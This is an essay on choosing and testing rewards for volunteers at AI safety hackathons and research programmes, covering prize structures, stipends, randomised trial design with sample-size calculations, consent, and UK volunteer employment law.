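Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, tracked code changes in 592 hackathon projects. More than half of the teams had said they planned to continue, but only about 5 percent of the projects were still active after five months. Teams that won one of a few prizes at a large event were more likely to keep working during the first six days, but winning did not predict whether a project lasted for months. The prize may not have caused even the short-term difference, because a good project gives its team a reason to continue whether or not it wins.

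### What to offer

The table lists a suggested default for each decision. "Experiment" means at least one randomised experiment supports the default, though none of these experiments involved AI safety volunteers.

| Decision | Suggested default | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Raising attendance | Cover travel and meals before paying for time | Judgement |
| Getting work finished | Set a short deadline, and reward people for meeting it if there is money | Experiment (journal referees) |
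| Improving quality | Publish the judging criteria and give early feedback | Judgement |
| Bringing people back | Have respected researchers recognise newcomers' work | Experiment (new Wikipedia editors) |
| Cash or none | Avoid giving everyone a tiny sum | Weaker evidence (small experiments that disagree) |
| Fixed or contingent | Make help with living costs fixed, and tie other payments to a clearly described product | Experiment for the first part (laboratory puzzles), judgement for the second |
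| Announced or surprise | Announce money in advance, and keep surprises for specific praise | Judgement (experiments on surprise awards conflict) |
| Public or private | Keep payments private, and ask before publicising praise | Experiment for the first part (key pressing for charity), judgement for the second |
| Ending a reward | Give the end date at the start, and let people rest before asking for more | Weaker evidence (cookie tasting and arithmetic) |

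The advice on cash applies to tiny sums. Larger payments do not necessarily do harm, and *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* cites a 2006 study in which pay did not undermine the motivation of developers working on Apache software.

A contingent reward can also pay for work after the event. Opportunity Hack, which runs hackathons for non-profits, typically pays about 20 percent of a prize straight away and the rest when the non-profit starts using the finished software. This gives winners a reason to finish, but it turns work they might have done for free into paid work. Paying this way works better for a tool that somebody needs than for an open-ended research question, where nobody can say in advance what would count as finished.

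Publicity can discourage beginners. A commenter on *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* worried more about publishing something poor than about missing a prize, and was more likely to enter contests if most people would not see the entry. This is only one person's experience, but an organiser could easily let teams see the judges' comments before deciding whether to publish their reports.

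Organisers need not keep paying for a reward just because they fear the effects of ending it. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Roland Fryer paid seven- and eight-year-olds in Dallas $2 for each book they read and passed a quiz on. Their reading comprehension improved. After the payments ended, the gains halved and were no longer statistically significant, but the children were no worse off than those who had never been paid.

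### Four ways to spend $2,000

If 300 people, in 100 teams of three, each work 20 hours at a sprint with $2,000 for rewards, the average reward is $6.67 per person, or $0.33 an hour. A similar sum provides much more per person at a smaller event. *AI Security Hackathon* (prince, 2025) advertised just over £2,000 in prizes for a 12-hour hackathon with 30 participants, which is about £67 per person, or £5.56 an hour.

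The organiser of the invented sprint could spend the money in four ways.

| Use | Who gains | What it could crowd out | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $2,000 | One team, at $667 per member | Interest in the most useful topic, and willingness to help other teams | Teams move to topics the judges are known to like and answer fewer of one another's questions |
| Ten prizes of $200 | Ten teams, at $67 per member | The same, and pride in the work if $3.33 an hour looks like a poor wage | Winners return less often than winners who were randomly given only a certificate |
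| Expenses of $100 each for 20 people | People who could not otherwise attend | Probably little, because nobody makes a profit | Recipients return less often than equally needy people who paid their own way |
| 20 more hours at $25 an hour for four people | Four researchers and their projects | Their teammates' willingness to continue unpaid | Teammates stop sooner than those on similar projects where nobody is paid |

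In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) randomly assigned entrants in a 54-hour weekend software contest in Mexico to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten prizes, ranging from $6,000 down to $600, with the same total. The two options are worth the same on average if every team has the same chance of winning. With one prize, 33 percent of entrants submitted a project, compared with 30 percent with ten, a difference that chance could easily explain. Judges rated the single-prize projects as more novel (p = 0.042), but not significantly better overall.

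Most entrants in both groups said they preferred several prizes, and so did the winner of the $15,000. An organiser who chose by surveying participants would therefore have picked the option that produced less novel work. But only 42 projects reached the judges, the prizes were far larger than $2,000, and everyone could win something, so the contest can't show whether either option is better than no cash. The programmers in the NASA contest worked longer for prizes worth $50 per person. Offering the same amount per person to 300 people would cost $15,000.

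Covering expenses and offering follow-on work help fewer people, but they can remove a specific obstacle. The Bogotá hub spent about $1,600 on catering for its 33 participants. At that rate $2,000 can't feed 300 people, but it can buy bus tickets or childcare for 20 of them. The organiser should ask about costs at sign-up, because people who can't afford to attend won't be there to claim expenses later.

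The $500 for each follow-on researcher covers only their time. Apart Research puts the average cost of supporting one participant in its Studio at about $1,000, mostly for staff. Four paid researchers without a mentor might therefore achieve less than two unpaid researchers who have one. The organiser should offer the paid hours to a whole team where possible, so that one member isn't earning $25 an hour while the other two do the same work unpaid.

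If a sprint's main goal is for newcomers to return, a sensible split would be $1,000 for ten people's expenses and $1,000 for 40 hours of follow-on work. The best reports could receive a certificate and written comments from the judges, which need no cash. This is a judgement, since nobody has compared the four uses in an experiment. The case for a single large prize is stronger if the goal is to find one unusual idea.

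The volunteers' time is worth far more than the rewards. Together they work 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If $2,000 bought 40 hours of an experienced mentor's time, and the mentoring stopped even ten teams from spending the weekend on a flawed experiment, it would save up to 600 hours. An organiser should consider mentoring before spending the money on rewards.

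### A $200 thank-you or larger stipends

Suppose a 13-week programme has $12,000 to spend on 60 volunteers, who each work ten hours a week. It could give everyone $200 as a thank-you, or it could give eight people who need the money $1,500 each, the amount AI Safety Camp has offered research leads.

A $200 thank-you for 130 hours of work comes to $1.54 an hour. For a volunteer who gives up $1,950 in wages, the thank-you would replace about a tenth of the lost pay, and the stipend about three quarters. Most of the thank-you money would go to people who could afford to take part anyway.

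If each stipend keeps one person who would otherwise have left, the $200 payments would have to keep eight extra people, or 13 percent of the group, to match the stipends. If half of the stipends went to people who would have stayed without them, the payments would need to keep only four, or 7 percent. The $100 gift card raised the share of referees who agreed to review by 8 percentage points, but a review takes hours rather than months, so expecting $200 to have the same effect on 130 hours of work would be optimistic.

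Promising the $200 at the start to everyone who finishes may make the project look like badly paid work. A surprise payment at the end avoids this but can't help anyone finish, and the next group will probably expect it. One sign of crowding out would be that volunteers do the required hours but stop doing optional work, such as commenting on other people's drafts.

A stipend could have the same effect if recipients have to justify every hour. Paying it monthly in advance, without timesheets, should reduce that risk, because payments that did not depend on the task did no detectable harm in the laboratory. Some people might take the money and leave, so the organiser could stop later payments to anyone who has clearly dropped out. The organiser could also make it easier to ask for help by privately asking everyone who gets a place the same question about money. They should answer it after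 selection, and mentors don't need to know who receives a stipend.

The stipends look like the better use of $12,000, but this conclusion rests on arithmetic and judgement rather than an experiment. It would change if few people needed the money or if many volunteers were leaving because they felt unappreciated. Even then, specific praise from a mentor would be worth trying before a $200 reward.

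### Running a trial

AI safety programmes have published little that would help an organiser choose rewards. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published results for a comparison group or set its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two reported the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

Some commenters on the audit suggested randomly choosing which strong applicants get a place. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that this could mean accepting slightly weaker fellows when time is short. Randomising a reward should be easier to accept, because everyone keeps their place and their mentor. A trial could work like this:

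1. People sign up before they know which reward they will be offered, and agree to take part in the study.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to the reward or to the usual terms. Teammates get the same terms, because they would otherwise compare offers.
3. Before the event, the organiser publishes the main outcome, the date for measuring it and the planned analysis.
4. Judges rate all the reports together, without seeing names or which group each team was in.
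5. The organiser measures who returns after the reward has ended, counting everyone assigned to each group, including those who dropped out.

To study whether the reward also changes who signs up, an organiser could mention it in advertisements at only some cities or universities, chosen at random.

Average ratings can mislead even when the judges don't know which teams were offered a reward. Suppose 20 of 50 teams submit a report without a reward, and the judges consider 10 of them good. With a reward, 30 of 50 teams submit and 12 reports are good. The share of good reports falls from 50 to 40 percent, although the reward produced two more good reports and may not have made anyone's work worse. The organiser should therefore count good reports as a share of all the teams assigned to each group. Counting all submitted reports would be less useful, especially now that AI can help people write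 them quickly.

"Return" should include work with other organisations, such as SPAR, but tracking it takes effort. Apart Research's chief executive said in the discussion of its 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, that the organisation had not had the capacity to track every participant's career. Sharing records between programmes would help, if participants agree. Thomas-Walters notes that Kairos is building a consent-based database of participants and applicants.

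A sensible main outcome would be whether volunteers take part in another AI safety project within six months. The organiser could also check after one month, but not in the first week, when people may just be resting.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 30 percent of volunteers normally return, and the organiser wants to be able to detect a rise to 40 percent. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

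*n* = [1.96 × √(2*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* is 0.30, *q* is 0.40 and *a* is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the organiser is looking for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which means it would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. The answer is 356 people in each group, or 712 in total.

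Detecting smaller effects takes much larger trials. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent would take about 1,377 people per group. A trial of the hypothetical 300-person sprint, with 150 per group, could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 46 percent or more. If the trial found no significant difference, the reward could still have done substantial good or harm.

#### Pooling several events

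Three sprints of 300 people would provide more than the 712 needed. The organiser should randomise people separately within each sprint, calculate the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in each, and then average the differences, giving more weight to larger sprints. Pooling participants across sprints instead could give the wrong answer. For example, if a sprint with a high return rate happened to reward a larger share of its participants, the reward would look more effective than it was.

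Every event should use the same reward and the same definition of return. People who come to several sprints should count only once and stay in their original group, so that someone who wins a reward in March doesn't become an unrewarded participant in June.

Pooling can also make a trial of stipends possible. Suppose 16 people ask for the eight $1,500 stipends, and the organiser decides by lottery. If the stipend raised the share who finish from 50 to 80 percent, a trial would need 39 people in each group to detect the difference. One round, with eight people in each group, would provide almost no evidence, but five rounds would supply enough people.

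#### Randomising whole sites

People in different teams at an in-person hub may also compare offers, so the organiser might prefer to give everyone there the same terms. But people at the same hub share an organiser, a venue and perhaps a university, so their decisions to return tend to be similar. Twenty people from one hub therefore provide less information than twenty from different places.

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, explain how to allow for this. The organiser multiplies the original sample size by

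1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

where *k* is the number of people at each site, and *r* is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between sites. If *r* is 0, the site makes no difference. If it is 1, everyone at a site does the same thing.

With 20 people per hub and an *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs 695 people in each group instead of 356. That is 35 hubs per group, and the event that included Bogotá had only 17 hubs in total. The trial would need even more people if the hubs varied in size, and at that event they submitted between 1 and 21 projects each.

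Randomising whole online sprints is harder still. With 300 people in each sprint, even an *r* of 0.01 would multiply the sample size by almost four, to about 1,420 people per group, which would take at least five sprints with the reward and five without. The *r* of 0.05 used here is an assumption, but an organiser can estimate the value from the return rates of past hubs. Randomising whole sites needs so many more people that it makes sense only if participants are likely to compare offers, or if the reward has to be the same for everyone at a site.

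### Consent and fairness

*Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) describes a field experiment on walking in Japan that offers a useful model. Before it began, the researchers obtained approval from a university ethics board and publicly registered their plan. Participants agreed to let the researchers use the step counts their phones recorded. Everyone who completed the study received 500 yen, but a trial with volunteers shouldn't copy that payment, because its comparison group would no longer be unpaid.

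At a sprint, the consent form should say that the organiser is comparing different ways of supporting participants, that chance decides who gets which, and which records the organiser will check later. It doesn't need to mention the suspected loss of motivation, because doing so could influence how people behave. Anyone who declines to join the study should keep their place at the sprint. Organisers who want to study past applicants can't assume that those people agreed to research on their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends asking for new consent or documenting another legitimate basis for using the data, and adding a research consent checkbox to future application forms.

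A lottery for stipends is fair only if there isn't enough money for everyone who needs one. An organiser who can afford a participant's bus ticket should not withhold it to create a comparison group. If the reward is a certificate or a small prize, the organiser could offer the comparison group something similar after the six-month check, when it can no longer affect the result.

### When a thank-you counts as pay

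Small payments can also have legal consequences, which vary by country. In Britain, the government guidance *Volunteer opportunities, rights and expenses* says volunteers may receive money for expenses such as food, travel and equipment. Any other payment or reward might make them employees or workers, who have rights such as the minimum wage. A promise of future paid work can have the same effect, so organisers should be careful about promising paid follow-on hours.

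The $200 thank-you is the riskiest of these options. The University of York warns that a standard payment to every volunteer, such as £100, is likely to be unacceptable as expenses because it doesn't reflect what each person spent. Any amount above a volunteer's actual expenses nearly always counts as taxable income, according to LITRG's *Payments to volunteers*, and the organisation may have to handle the tax.

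Someone called a volunteer can still legally be a worker. In January 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled that a volunteer coastguard officer named Groom had been one. Groom's handbook described the role as voluntary and said there was no contract of employment, but officers could claim an hourly payment for certain activities and had to follow reasonable instructions while on duty (Dannourah and Brennan, 2026, *Can a volunteer be a worker?*). The court held that this created a contract whenever Groom attended an activity that qualified for payment, even though officers were free to stay away and did not have to claim the money.

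Most sprint participants choose their own topic and take few instructions, so the ruling may not apply to them. A part-time programme that sets tasks, expects regular attendance and pays by the hour looks much more like the coastguard. An organiser planning $1,500 stipends should therefore get local advice before announcing them, and may decide to treat the recipients openly as paid researchers. Participants from abroad should also check their visas. NCVO, which supports voluntary organisations in England, says some people are allowed to volunteer in Britain but not to do voluntary work under a contract.
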